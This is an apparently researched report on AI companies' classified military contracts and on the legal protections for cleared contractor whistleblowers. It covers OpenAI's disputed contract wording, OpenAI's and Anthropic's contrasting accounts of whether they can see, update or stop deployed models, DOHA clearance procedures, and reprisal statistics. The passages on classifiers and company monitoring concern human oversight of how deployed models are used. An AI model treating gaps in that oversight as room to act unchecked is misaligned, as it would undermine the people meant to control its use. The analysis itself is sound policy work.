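A military customer may have good reasons to want fewer refusals, since an analyst who studies bombs needs answers that the public should not get. But OpenAI also relied on refusals as a protection. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told employees in late February that the government would not force a model to perform a task it had refused. That concession provides much less protection if the model rarely refuses.

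The parties disagree about whether the wording was ever in force.

| Who | Account | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The Intercept | The wording is in a released contract document, and a paper that both sides signed on February 6 indicates that OpenAI accepted P00003 | The government now says it released the wrong version |
| OpenAI | The department proposed the wording in a draft; OpenAI rejected it, and the executed agreement omits it | OpenAI has not released the full agreement |
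| Justice Department lawyer | First confirmed that this was the executed contract, withdrew that within hours, and days later said it was not the final version | The lawyer promised the correct version but gave no date |
| Defense Department | The phrase is not in any "active" contract with OpenAI | An earlier contract could have contained it |

The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received is marked as a draft. Trevor Tiedeman, a Defense Department official, suggested there had been "stray voltage or wires crossing" and promised a full explanation, but then stopped responding.

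OpenAI's denial is specific, and an agency can release the wrong file. The February 6 paper is harder to explain, unless another version of P00003 existed that day. The February 27 agreement could show what OpenAI finally accepted, but the government blacked out the text under the same heading on mission models. The Intercept disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, which gives it a stake against OpenAI but does not change the documents.

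Some OpenAI employees presumably know which account is right, but the SF-312 or the company's confidentiality agreement probably keeps them from revealing it.

### What cleared staff can see and stop

OpenAI's best argument is that its cloud arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits, partly by running and updating classifiers, which are programs that flag or block certain requests. On a classified network, only cleared people can look at what a classifier has caught. Without cleared employees, OpenAI would have to rely on the department's account of how it used the model. Safety researchers may also recognize faults that a soldier would miss, and they know how to repair them.

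Anthropic has described almost the opposite position. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported in April that the company had told the federal appeals court in Washington it could neither see nor shut down its models once the Pentagon deployed them. It added that the department could test them beforehand. Newsday carried an Associated Press account of the same filing. According to the news site AIChief, a witness named Ramasamy said in a declaration that Anthropic could not install an update without the Pentagon's approval and action.

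| | OpenAI's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing how the military uses the model | Can verify its limits independently | Cannot see what government users type |
| Changing the model or its filters | Runs and updates its own safety stack | Needs the Pentagon to approve and install changes |
| Stopping a use | Filters can block requests; the company can end the contract | Has no remote "kill switch" |
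| Role of cleared staff | Engineers help users; researchers are "in the loop" | Cleared staff took part in development |

OpenAI was answering public anger over its deal and wanted to show that it had control. Anthropic was fighting a designation based partly on the fear that it would interfere with military operations, so it wanted to show that it had no control. Anthropic's account deserves somewhat more weight because the company made its claims in court. Those claims also fit Amodei's statement that he did not know whether his company's tools had played a part in the airstrike on the Iranian school.

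Ramasamy also said that, to his knowledge, Anthropic was the only AI company whose cleared personnel had done such development work. If he was right on both points, a company's cleared staff can help build a model without the company being able to see what the military does with it.

OpenAI's employees may see more, but how much they see depends on technical systems and on the government. Fortune (2026) reported on March 2 that OpenAI's limits relied partly on systems it still planned to build. Even with those systems running, the department could let a researcher examine errors in a supply program but deny her access to a targeting program on need-to-know grounds, and she might never learn that the targeting program existed.

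She also could not veto a lawful operation that she thought was wrong. NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions* reports that in early March Altman told staff the department would listen to OpenAI's technical expertise but did not want its opinion on whether military actions were good ideas. His examples were the strike on Iran and the invasion of Venezuela. "You don't get to weigh in on that," he said, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*.

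Critics doubt that company employees can police a customer. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, told The Intercept that the contracts show engineers working "in lockstep" with the department on surveillance and targeting. The clause on engineers partly supports her, since their stated task is to help the government use the system. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, sees a conflict of interest when companies assess the risks of their own products. She was talking about the risk forecasts, but a researcher whose employer profits from a contract has the same conflict when judging whether the customer has broken it.

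The wording of the limits is also a problem. The March clauses prohibit "deliberate" tracking and "intentional" surveillance. Suppose an OpenAI classifier flags requests from an Army unit that is sorting location records bought from a data broker, and some of the records are about Americans. A cleared researcher who sees the requests has to decide whether they break the clauses.

*Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) explains why a cleared researcher might not be able to tell whether a search counts as surveillance of Americans. When the government buys data in bulk, it tends to describe the Americans included as incidental, so a defense unit could deny that it meant to track them. The government has also long argued that searching data it already holds is not surveillance. Its legal reasoning on such purchases is secret, and no independent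 court has reviewed it. Laperruque also asks what would stop an intelligence agency from having another defense office run a task on its behalf. To recognize such a case, the researcher would need to know which agency the search was really for.

If she concluded that the unit had crossed the line, OpenAI could change its filters to block the requests or threaten to leave. Either decision would be the company's, and threatening to leave could cost it a deal worth up to $200 million.

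Cleared researchers are therefore a more convincing safeguard against a faulty model than against misuse of a working one. If a model misreads a target, the department usually wants the fault fixed, so it has good reason to show the researchers the problem. But officials who want to use a model in a way OpenAI forbids may also control what the researchers see.

### Whom they can tell

The researcher in this example can report through the secure routes described earlier, such as to a cleared manager or an inspector general. Section 4701 may protect her, but it is unclear whether it covers work under other transaction agreements.

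The wording of OpenAI's agreement could help a cleared employee who reports a breach. Many of its published limits require the department to obey named laws, such as the Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. A breach would often also break a law, which would make it easier to report under section 4701. Anthropic had asked for bans on two uses, whether or not they were legal. Its limits were stricter, but an employee who reported a breach of them might have been able to show only a breach of contract.

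This advantage could disappear if the law changes. OpenAI says its agreement holds the department to the surveillance and weapons rules in force at signing, even if the government later relaxes them. The department could then break the agreement without breaking the law. The researcher would have to report the breach under another subject, such as abuse of authority.

A cleared employee also needs someone at the company who can act on what she reports. Ending OpenAI's agreement would normally involve senior executives and perhaps directors, some of whom may have no clearance. In its statement on the agreement, OpenAI does not name a cleared official to receive such concerns and makes no promise about reprisals. A company could use its whistleblowing policy to name that official, promise no reprisals and set aside a secure room for the conversation. Anthropic, Google and xAI did not answer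 The Intercept's questions about their contracts, so outsiders know even less about how their cleared staff would raise a concern.

### Public objections from staff

Fortune (2026) reported that within days of the deal, Leo Gao, who works on alignment at OpenAI, criticized the company on X for accepting "all lawful purposes" and then adding "window dressing" to suggest further limits. Altman conceded that the deal "was definitely rushed" but said OpenAI had moved quickly to calm the conflict between the military and Anthropic.

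Fortune does not identify Gao as a cleared employee, and anyone could have made the same criticism by comparing the published clauses with OpenAI's description of them. A cleared colleague could lawfully make that comparison too, but readers might take her words as a hint about what she had seen. If the unpublished text contradicted the published text, she could not say so.

Cleared staff can also object less visibly by withdrawing from the work. The company must report a withdrawal to the government but not to the public, so a lack of protest from cleared employees is poor evidence that they approve of how the military uses their models.

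### The unpublished White House framework

In August 2026, several outlets reported that AI companies were working with the White House on secret safety rules. The reports were largely accurate, though the rules concern the release of new models rather than their use by the military. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) describes a voluntary arrangement that gives the government a 30-day preview of the most capable models. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The White House declined to publish the framework, although it is unclassified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

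Officials met company representatives the next day. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that the preview would apply only to models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". The AI Now Institute objected that only the participating companies would know the details. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reported that lawmakers were attacking the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

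Semafor took a milder view, arguing that the government had not yet worked out much that it could hide. That may well have been true in August, but it is a weaker reason to keep the document private once companies begin to rely on it.

The SF-312 covers the classified thresholds but not the framework. An employee who leaked the framework would probably still break her company's confidentiality agreement.

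The White House has been more open since. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #83* that on September 29 President Trump published an AI safety accord signed by six companies. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and had set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Outside auditors would partly address Khlaaf's objection to companies assessing themselves. But they would need clearances and a need-to-know to examine a classified deployment, and the government would decide whether they got them.

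## What tribunals decide when a clearance is denied or revoked

A cleared researcher can check how the military uses her company's model only while she keeps her access. If the government proposes to revoke an ordinary clearance, a contractor's employee can take her case to an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA), which is under the Department of Defense's general counsel. The judge decides whether to trust her with classified information. A court can consider whether her employer treated her unlawfully, but it will rarely review the merits of the government's decision on her clearance.

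### How contractor employees got a hearing

William Greene, an aeronautical engineer, managed a company that did work for the Navy. In 1953 the Navy withdrew his access because of alleged Communist associations. His company had no other work for him, and he could not find another job in his field. Officials had relied on statements from informants whom he never got to question.

In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled eight to one for Greene, holding that neither Congress nor the president had clearly authorized officials to revoke a person's clearance based on statements from witnesses he could not confront. The Court did not decide whether the Constitution would allow such a revocation. In February 1960, President Eisenhower signed Executive Order 10865, which gave contractor employees a hearing and, with exceptions, the right to cross-examine witnesses.

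The eCFR's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Program* (1992) carries out the order. If the government relies on a colleague's statement about a disputed fact, the employee can normally question that colleague. She cannot if an agency head certifies that the colleague is a confidential intelligence informant whose exposure would substantially harm the national interest. The judge can also consider relevant classified records that she is not allowed to see. In both cases she gets as full a summary as security permits, and only the Secretary of Defense or another agency head can make the final decision against her. An agency head can also skip the hearing after determining that it would be incompatible with national security.

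### From the company's report to the appeal

Suppose an AI company sends DCSA an adverse report about an engineer. If DCSA cannot find that her clearance is "clearly consistent with the national interest", it refers the case to DOHA. DOHA can let her keep the clearance, order more investigation or send her a statement of reasons, which lists the allegations.

The employee has 20 days to answer under oath and must admit or deny each allegation separately. If she wants a hearing, she must request it in that answer. If neither she nor the government's lawyer requests one, a judge decides on the written record. If she does not answer in time, the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals can have her clearance revoked without hearing her side.

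At the hearing, she can bring a lawyer and call witnesses. The government's lawyer has to present evidence for any allegation she disputes, but she has the final burden of persuading the judge that she should keep her clearance. If the judge rules against her on June 1, 2027, she must file a notice of appeal by June 16 and a brief by July 16. The Appeal Board looks for harmful errors and accepts no new evidence. If she loses, she cannot reapply until June 1, 2028, and an employer has to start the application for her.

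A senior defense official, with the general counsel's agreement, can suspend an employee's clearance during the case if there is a reasonable basis to believe her access poses an imminent threat.

An employer has a good deal of influence over whether a cleared employee gets a hearing. The regulation does not provide one when an employee loses access because she no longer needs it, so a manager can end her access by moving her off the classified project, without accusing her of anything. If the company dismisses her while her case is pending, DOHA normally stops the case. It continues the case, however, if the hearing has begun or a judge has already decided, or if the government had suspended her clearance and she asks in writing to proceed. An engineer on an interim clearance has even less protection, because the government can withdraw it without a hearing during the background investigation.

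### How judges treat mishandled information

Judges apply national guidelines, which the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992) incorporates for decisions made since June 8, 2017. Three of the thirteen matter most to someone accused of mishandling information:

- **Guideline K, handling protected information.** It covers unauthorized disclosure and storage, attempts to see material without a need-to-know, and carelessness that continues after a warning.
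- **Guideline M, use of information technology.** It covers unauthorized access to a system, and putting forbidden software or classified files on one.
- **Guideline E, personal conduct.** It covers dishonesty, especially lying to investigators, so an employee who hides a small violation can turn it into a much larger problem.

Under Guideline K, a violation counts less against an employee if it was inadvertent, she reported it promptly, nothing suggests a compromise and there is no pattern. Poor training or unclear instructions can also count in her favor. An engineer who pastes a sentence from a Secret report into an ordinary company chat and reports it the same day has a reasonable case, but one who takes a classified test log home to prepare a complaint has a much weaker one. The regulation requires the judge to consider her motive, but Guideline K makes no exception for whistleblowers,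 and she could have used a secure channel.

Guideline K also covers proprietary information. An engineer who sends a journalist her company's unpublished test results could therefore risk her clearance even if the government has no interest in the results. A lawyer complains in a ClearanceJobs column that the guidelines are broad enough to cover almost any concern an official can think of.

### Federal employees, SCI and the 2026 reversal

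The regulation does not cover SCI or special access programs, and civil servants have a separate procedure. Mondaq's *Overview of the Security Clearance Process in the DOD* says that contractor employees get a hearing before the government revokes a clearance, while defense civilians get one afterwards. According to DOHA's *Personal Appearance Program*, DOHA judges only recommend a result in civilian and military cases. An appeals board in the employee's own part of the department then decides.

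| Person and access | Hearing | Final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Company employee, up to Top Secret | DOHA judge | The judge, or the DOHA Appeal Board |
| Defense civilian or service member | DOHA judge | Appeals board of the person's own component |
| Company employee, SCI that DCSA adjudicates | DOHA judge, since February 2026 | Apparently an appeals board, as for civilians |
| Company employee, Air Force special access program | None, since January 2026 | The Air Force |

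The procedures for SCI eligibility cases changed twice in just over a year. ClearanceJobs' *New DCSA Due Process and Appeals Procedure* (2025) reported that DCSA would hold hearings itself before deciding the cases of civilians, service members, and contractor employees whose SCI eligibility it adjudicated. Ordinary contractor clearances stayed with DOHA. That July, ClearanceJobs' *DoD Clarifies Changes to Security Clearance Due Process Procedures for Certain Groups* (2025) called the changes promising because people would keep their right to a DOHA hearing as well.

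On February 6, 2026, the Department of War's general counsel, Earl Matthews, ended the DCSA hearings because an older executive order requires a personal appearance before an authority "other than the investigating entity", and DCSA runs the background investigations. Matthews also found that DCSA had failed to allow people lawyers and witnesses as the rules required. The department's *Legal Determination* (2026) declares the decisions from those hearings void and sends the cases to DOHA. Even people who had won can face a new hearing at DOHA if the earlier result probably harmed national security.

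A Justice Department opinion of May 11 extended the principle to defense intelligence organizations that conduct supplemental investigations of their own personnel, according to ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon Legal Opinion Ends DCSA Security Clearance Hearing Program* (2026). This should help an AI company's employee who needs SCI access, because a separate body will hear the case. But the Matthews memorandum preserves agency heads' power to suspend access to SCI or special access programs at any time.

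Federal News Network (2026) reported in January that the Air Force no longer grants hearings in appeals over special access programs, either to contractors or to its own people. OpenAI advertises for staff to run security for special access programs, so its employees could fall under this policy if they work on an Air Force program.

### *Egan* and the limits of judicial review

In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review the Navy's reasons for denying a clearance to Thomas Egan, a laborer at a submarine base. The Navy had denied the clearance chiefly because of his criminal record, then removed him from his job. The Court called a clearance decision a "sensitive and inherently discretionary judgment call" that belongs to the executive branch. Officials must predict whether a person might someday compromise secrets,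 and the Court thought outsiders were poorly placed to review that prediction. The Board could still check whether the job needed a clearance and whether Egan had received the required procedures.

Lower courts have applied *Egan* well beyond the Board. In *Jason Lee v. Merrick Garland*, the D.C. Circuit held that it bars constitutional claims as well as statutory ones. The FBI had revoked Lee's clearance after he failed three polygraphs, and he alleged that the real reasons were his race, national origin and protected speech. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit called *Egan* a "nonjurisdictional limit" but still relied on it to reject a retaliation claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026).

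Mark Zaid, a lawyer who has represented whistleblowers, won a recent ruling against the government after a presidential memorandum revoked his clearance without the usual process. In December the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) found that the government had not meaningfully rebutted evidence that it revoked his clearance because of his clients. The court blocked enforcement of the memorandum against him, and the government appealed on January 6, 2026 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*). According to Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al*, a government lawyer argued at the May hearing that courts could not review a president's revocation even if the reason was a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe. The district court's ruling would do little for a company engineer who lost after a normal DOHA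 hearing.

### When the employer relies on the lost clearance

*Egan* concerned a government employer, but it can also protect a private one. *Johnson v. Raytheon*, decided by a divided Fifth Circuit panel (Dennis, 2024), involved Dana Johnson, an engineer with thirty years at the company. Johnson had told managers that Raytheon was misleading the Navy about radar software and damaged equipment. He said the company responded by monitoring him and reporting false security violations. The Navy investigated and found that he had run an unauthorized network-analysis program more than 100 times and used another customer's computer without permission. The government revoked his clearance, and Raytheon fired him.

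Johnson sued for retaliation under the False Claims Act. The court held that it could not consider whether the monitoring, the report or the dismissal was a pretext, because that would require asking whether the Navy's findings were wrong. It could consider only his complaint that a member of the security staff had twice told him to stop raising problems with the Navy, and it found those incidents too minor to count as retaliation. Judge Stephen Higginson dissented from the extension of *Egan* to a private whistleblower's dismissal. The full court declined to rehear the case (Jenner & Block's *Fifth Circuit Holds It Lacks Subject Matter Jurisdiction to Review False Claims*).

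The ruling is worrying for contractor whistleblowers because a company can start the process with its own report and, if the government accepts the accusation, rely on that acceptance in court. But the Fifth Circuit left some room for other plaintiffs, since Johnson had offered no evidence that Raytheon could have moved him to uncleared work or had kept other people who lost their clearances for similar violations.

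*Zeinali v. Raytheon* (Ninth Circuit, 2011) is a better precedent for an engineer in California. Raytheon had fired an engineer of Iranian descent after the government denied him a clearance. He argued that his job did not really require one, and he had evidence that Raytheon had kept engineers of other backgrounds who had lost their clearances. He did not dispute the denial itself, so the court could judge his claims without examining the government's decision.

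Most jobs at AI companies don't require a clearance, so an AI company would find it harder than a specialist defense contractor to argue that it had no other work for an employee whose clearance was denied or revoked. The employee should therefore collect evidence of vacancies and of how the company treated colleagues in the same position, rather than try to prove in court that the government misjudged her.

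### The bans on retaliatory clearance decisions

Inspectors general can examine some of what courts cannot. Section 3341(j) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *War and National Defense*, forbids agency personnel to deny, suspend or revoke a clearance because of a lawful protected disclosure. Since 2018 it has expressly covered employees of contractors and subcontractors. The White House's *Protecting Whistleblowers with Access to Classified Information* (2012), also known as Presidential Policy Directive 19 (PPD-19), contains a similar ban that applies to every executive branch agency.

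PPD-19 does not define "employee", but it defines eligibility for access partly by reference to Executive Order 10865, which concerns only industry. The better reading is therefore that its ban on retaliatory clearance decisions covers contractors' staff. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2018 that the intelligence agencies' own policy under the directive included contractors in its clearance protections.

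| | Section 3341(j) | PPD-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor employees | Expressly included | Probably included |
| Investigation | Inspector general, normally within 180 days | Agency's inspector general |
| Relief if the claim succeeds | Agency must take corrective action, which may include back pay and up to $300,000 in damages | Inspector general recommends; agency head must consider |
| Further review | Director of National Intelligence | Panel of three inspectors general, if the chair agrees to convene it |
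| Lawsuit over the clearance decision | No | Creates no right to one |

An employee has 90 days to appeal under section 3341(j). She needs to show only that her disclosure contributed to the decision. But the agency can win by showing that it would probably have done the same anyway, and the reviewer must give "the utmost deference" to the agency's view of the security threat. She cannot appeal an investigative suspension of up to a year, which is long enough for a company to replace her. The provision meant to let government employees keep their jobs during an appeal does not help her, because she works for a company.

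The ban also applies to agency officials, not company managers. If a manager sends DCSA a malicious report and an honest official believes it, the company may have retaliated without any official doing so. The engineer could argue that her disclosure still contributed to the decision through the manager's report, but section 3341(j) does not clearly settle the point. Section 4701 gives her a more direct claim against the company.

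Section 3341(j) is in force, and no published order appears to have revoked PPD-19. The status of the Department of Defense's own instructions is less certain. Its *DoD Implementation of Presidential Policy Directive 19* (2013) directs DOHA judges to "consider and resolve" reprisal claims when they decide clearance cases. It also requires the department's inspector general to hold the agency to clear and convincing evidence, a much tougher standard for the agency than the one in section 3341(j). The Department of War's *Directive-Type Memorandums* lists July 31, 2026 as the memorandum's expiry date. The department had extended it several times, but an employee should check that it is still current before relying on it.

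### What the published decisions leave out

The regulation requires DOHA to publish redacted versions of its decisions. DOHA posts its Appeal Board's decisions by year, including those about contractors for more than 30 other agencies. These decisions are a better guide to how judges treat security violations than to why companies report them. Even if a manager reported an engineer out of spite, a judge who believes she copied a classified file still has to decide whether to trust her.

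Court opinions give more detail about the disclosures themselves. Johnson's four complaints about Raytheon did not help him once the government had accepted that the violations had occurred. In *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012), an FBI employee said that colleagues had made false security accusations in retaliation for his discrimination complaint. The D.C. Circuit held that *Egan* did not bar a claim that the colleagues had knowingly lied, because the claim concerned people who had reported him, not the trained security staff who decide on clearances. The Fifth Circuit concluded that this reasoning could not help Johnson, because investigators had confirmed the accusations against him but had rejected those against the FBI employee as unfounded.

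Many disputes never produce a decision. If an employee resigns, settles with the company or moves to uncleared work, DOHA usually has nothing to decide. In 2014 the DoD Office of Inspector General found that contractor personnel involved in misconduct were avoiding adjudication, and it wanted cases to continue after a contractor's employee lost access. That would have caught more offenders, but also given more wrongly accused people a chance to clear their names. A whistleblower therefore cannot work out her chances of winning from the share of published cases that employees win.

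### One engineer, two outcomes

Suppose an engineer in California tells the Defense Department's inspector general that her company faked safety results on a defense contract. Two weeks later, the company reports her for copying a classified test log to an unapproved drive. The government suspends her clearance and the company dismisses her. She files a reprisal complaint under section 4701 and asks DOHA in writing to continue her clearance case.

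In the first outcome, the inspector general finds that the company had only warned other employees who made the same mistake. The agency head orders the company to reinstate her with back pay. But the DOHA judge finds that she copied the log deliberately and revokes her clearance. Both findings can be right, since the company may have punished a real violation more harshly because of her disclosure. She returns to the company but cannot do classified work. After a year she can reapply, but only if the company is willing to sponsor her.

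In the second outcome, the judge accepts that she copied the log by accident and lets her keep her clearance. By then the company has given her place on the project to someone else, and the program manager does not want her back. The decision makes her eligible for access but does not give her a need-to-know or a job.

An employee who wins her clearance case can ask the Defense Department for lost earnings within a year, but she must prove by clear and convincing evidence that its gross negligence caused the loss. Even if she proves this, the department will not pay her legal fees or compensate her for missed opportunities. Her claim against the company is more promising. Because the government decided in her favor, a court does not have to question a decision to revoke her clearance in order to examine why the company reported and dismissed her.

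## What complaint records and lawsuits show

Contractor employees who lose their jobs after reporting misconduct on a defense contract usually complain first to the Defense Department's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG). In the latest detailed figures, from 2022, defense inspectors general fully investigated 12 percent of the complaints they closed and confirmed reprisal in 11 percent of their reprisal investigations. These figures also include soldiers and civil servants, and don't show who held a clearance.

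### From complaint to finding

From April to September 2022, DoD OIG and the inspectors general of the armed services and defense agencies together received 1,025 complaints and closed 988, some of them from earlier periods, according to DoD OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress*.

| Outcome | Complaints | Share of those closed |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without investigation | 783 | 79% |
| Withdrawn by the complainant | 67 | 7% |
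| Settled through DoD OIG | 22 | 2% |
| Fully investigated | 116 | 12% |

Of the 116 investigations, 98 concerned reprisal, and the inspectors general confirmed it in 11. The other 18 concerned attempts to stop service members from contacting Congress or an inspector general. About 1 percent of all closed complaints ended in a finding of reprisal, and about 3 percent ended in either a finding or a settlement.

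A contractor's employee may have had a better chance of an investigation than the table suggests. The 783 complaints closed without an investigation include those from civil servants whom DoD OIG referred to the Office of Special Counsel. Other complaints came too late or did not describe anything that looked like reprisal.

None of the 11 successful complainants worked for a contractor. Nine were service members and two were government employees. One of the two worked at DCSA, under the official who ran its vetting directorate.

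Congress changed the requirements for semiannual reports in December 2022, and the next report left out the complaint counts. From October 2022 to March 2023, DoD OIG closed four of its own reprisal investigations and confirmed one case, against the contractor Systems & Technology Research. DoD OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) lists nine such investigations for April to September 2025, including one confirmed case against Honeywell.

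Three of the eight unsuccessful cases from 2025 were complaints by service members against senior officers or officials. The report does not describe the other five, so the one successful case from a contractor's employee may have been the only such case or one of as many as six. The summary of DoW OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026), from the same office under the department's newer name, combines reprisal cases and cases of misconduct by senior officials in a total of 15 administrative investigations for October 2025 to March 2026.

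An older report counted contractors separately. Simmons's *The Stats Don't Lie* reports that 54 of 274 complaints in one period came under the contractor statute, then numbered section 2409. Investigators took up only a few of the 54 and confirmed none. Simmons, a lawyer, concluded that companies' compliance programs were working, but that doesn't follow, because investigators could not have confirmed reprisal in the complaints they didn't investigate.

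### Settlements

Contractor employees have probably obtained relief through settlements more often than through confirmed findings. In late 2017, DoD OIG began offering mediation by its own neutral attorneys, starting with contractor cases. Federal News Network's *New tactics by DoD inspector general mean more whistleblower cases resolved* reports 82 resolved cases, a large majority of them from contractor employees, with 36 resolved in a single six-month period. In fiscal 2021, the office settled 29 complaints and closed 12 military and contractor reprisal investigations, according to Whistleblower Network News' *DoD OIG Releases FY 2021 Whistleblower Program Data*.

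Both sides must agree to mediation. An employee might get money, a neutral reference or temporary reinstatement while she looks for another job. The company could offer a cleared engineer her old position but could not promise to restore her clearance, because the government decides that.

A settlement does not prove that the company retaliated. Some companies settle to avoid the cost of an investigation, and others because they expect to lose. Counting every settlement as a proven reprisal would therefore overstate the number of strong complaints, though a count of how often employees get some relief would be too low without settlements.

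### Comparison with federal employees

The Merit Systems Protection Board's figures for civil servants look worse at the final stage, but the Board and the inspectors general count different things.

| | Civil servants at the Board, fiscal 2025 | Defense complaints, April to September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | 156 of 944 closed appeals (17%) | 22 of 988 closed complaints (2%) |
| Reached a decision or full investigation | 175 appeals with a disclosure claim | 98 reprisal investigations |
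| Reprisal found | 6 (3%) | 11 (11%) |

The higher rate in the defense figures is not evidence that contractor employees are three times as likely to win. Many of the Board's cases had already been through the Office of Special Counsel, where some of the strongest may have settled. A Board judge also hears evidence and argument from both sides before deciding. An inspector general's finding comes earlier in the process, and in a contractor's case the agency head must still decide what to do about it.

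Similar problems affect comparisons between inspectors general. *DHS Treatment of Whistleblowers Under Investigation by GAO*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, quotes Barry Angeline and Dan McCabe, two former contractor employees at the Department of Homeland Security. They calculated that the department's inspector general reviewed 3,144 retaliation complaints in fiscal 2019 to 2025 and confirmed 11, or 0.35 percent. They put the confirmation rate at other federal watchdogs at 3 to 8 percent.

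The 2022 defense figures fall below that range when calculated from closed complaints and above it when calculated from reprisal investigations. Angeline and McCabe's comparison is fair only if the other offices also calculated their rates from the complaints they reviewed. Homeland Security's rate is still very low, about a third of the defense rate even when both are calculated from complaints.

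All these rates include weak complaints. An employee can file a complaint without a lawyer, and some people complain about unfair treatment that had nothing to do with a disclosure. An engineer who has a dated report to a listed recipient and an email showing that her manager resented it should have a much better chance than 1 percent, though the figures do not show how much better.

### Delays and unfinished remedies

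In 2017, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed how DoD OIG handled civilian and contractor cases. It analyzed data on cases closed in fiscal 2013 to 2015 and examined a random sample of 178 cases closed in 2015. Contractor investigations took an average of 285 days in fiscal 2015, compared with a goal of 180, according to the law firm Constantine Cannon's *GAO Critiques DOD OIG Process for Investigating Whistleblower Retaliation*.

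About 29 percent of the DoD OIG staff GAO interviewed said they had seen colleagues or managers in the reprisal unit act in ways they considered biased. The office also failed to document when investigators stepped aside over a conflict of interest, so it could not check whether its safeguards worked. These findings are about a decade old, and perceived bias does not prove the office decided cases wrongly. Recent semiannual reports give no average time for contractor cases, so it is hard to tell whether the office now handles them faster.

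Relief can also take a long time after a finding is confirmed. The agency head should decide within 30 days of receiving the inspector general's report. DoD OIG's Honeywell report appears to date from late April 2025, judging by the reports numbered just before and after it. In August the Air Force said the case was still under review, and it remained open at the end of September.

In a 2024 case against L.C. Industries, a Mississippi contractor, the Army gave a different reason for the delay, telling DoD OIG in August 2025 that action was "pending litigation". Action was also pending in the Systems & Technology Research case when the inspector general reported it. No order for reinstatement or back pay appears in any of the three entries. An employee in this position can sue without waiting for the agency, but she may have to pay a lawyer for years even though an inspector general has already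 agreed with her.

### GAO's review of other agencies and the missing notices

GAO's *Improvements Needed to Ensure Effective Implementation* examined the first two and a half years of section 4712, starting in July 2013, when it was still a pilot program. The review covered 14 executive departments but not the Defense Department, because its contractors come under section 4701.

The departments' inspectors general received 127 reprisal complaints. They decided that the pilot did not cover 51 and declined to investigate, referred elsewhere or otherwise disposed of another 32 (National Law Review). They investigated the remaining 44. By the end of the period, they had completed 27 investigations and had not confirmed reprisal in any, according to POGO's *Govt Watchdog Finds Flaws in Implementation of Contractor Whistleblower Law*.

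POGO accepted that there might have been no reprisal in any of the 27 cases, but it found the result worrying because it had previously seen DoD OIG interpret contractors' protections too narrowly. A rough calculation supports its concern. If each investigation had an 11 percent chance of success, the rate in the 2022 defense figures, all 27 would fail only about one time in 25. Narrow interpretation could explain the result, but the early complaints may also have been unusually weak. Some of the 51 excluded employees may have worked under older contracts that the pilot did not cover.

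GAO also found that many new contracts lacked the required clause that obliges companies to inform employees of their rights. It recommended better guidance for inspectors general and steps to make employees aware of their protections.

The Defense Department later had a similar problem. In a 2023 audit of 235 contracts from fiscal 2020, DoD OIG found that some lacked required whistleblower clauses and that 96, or 41 percent, contained a clause meant for other agencies. The auditors recommended that the department add controls to its contract-writing process and that contracting officers review the clauses. It is unclear how fully the department has carried out these recommendations.

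The DoD Office of Inspector General warned that missing contract clauses could leave fewer employees aware of their rights and reduce the number of important disclosures. The rights come from the statute, so an engineer keeps them even if an official forgets a clause. But she may miss the three-year deadline to complain if nobody tells her she can. Staff working under an other transaction agreement are even less likely to receive a notice, since these agreements do not include procurement clauses by default.

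### When a customer or partner removes the worker

AI engineers who work at a military command or a partner company can lose their position there even if their own employer doesn't want them to leave. A recent inspector general's case and a lawsuit show whom they might hold responsible.

DoW OIG's *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation Goldbelt Integrated Logistics Services, LLC Crane, Indiana* (2026) concerns an employee who gave Navy investigators information about a government civilian. The civilian then directed Goldbelt, the employee's company, to remove the employee from the contract. The inspector general confirmed reprisal by both the civilian and the company.

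According to DoD OIG (2026), Goldbelt discharged the employee on July 27, 2023. The report came out almost 32 months later, in March 2026. Its case number begins with "20231106", which suggests the complaint arrived on November 6, 2023. If so, the investigation took more than 28 months, nearly five times the 180 days the statute normally allows.

The finding is encouraging for an engineer whose military customer wants her removed. Goldbelt was found responsible even though a government employee had told it to act, so a company cannot assume that following such an instruction will protect it. But a court might see the facts differently, and a company could still have a defense if the directive was nondiscretionary and came from an official with authority to issue it.

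*Angeline v. ATCS* concerned a removal by another contractor. The plaintiff was apparently the same Barry Angeline who criticized the Homeland Security inspector general. The judge let his claim against the prime contractor continue, but did not base that decision on the theory that a worker can sue any contractor in the chain.

Suppose an AI company places an engineer with Palantir, and Palantir sends her away after she reports that test results are false. To sue Palantir, she would want evidence that its managers acted as her employer by setting her hours, giving her daily tasks and deciding whether to end her placement. If they only asked the AI company to replace her, her claim against Palantir would be much weaker.

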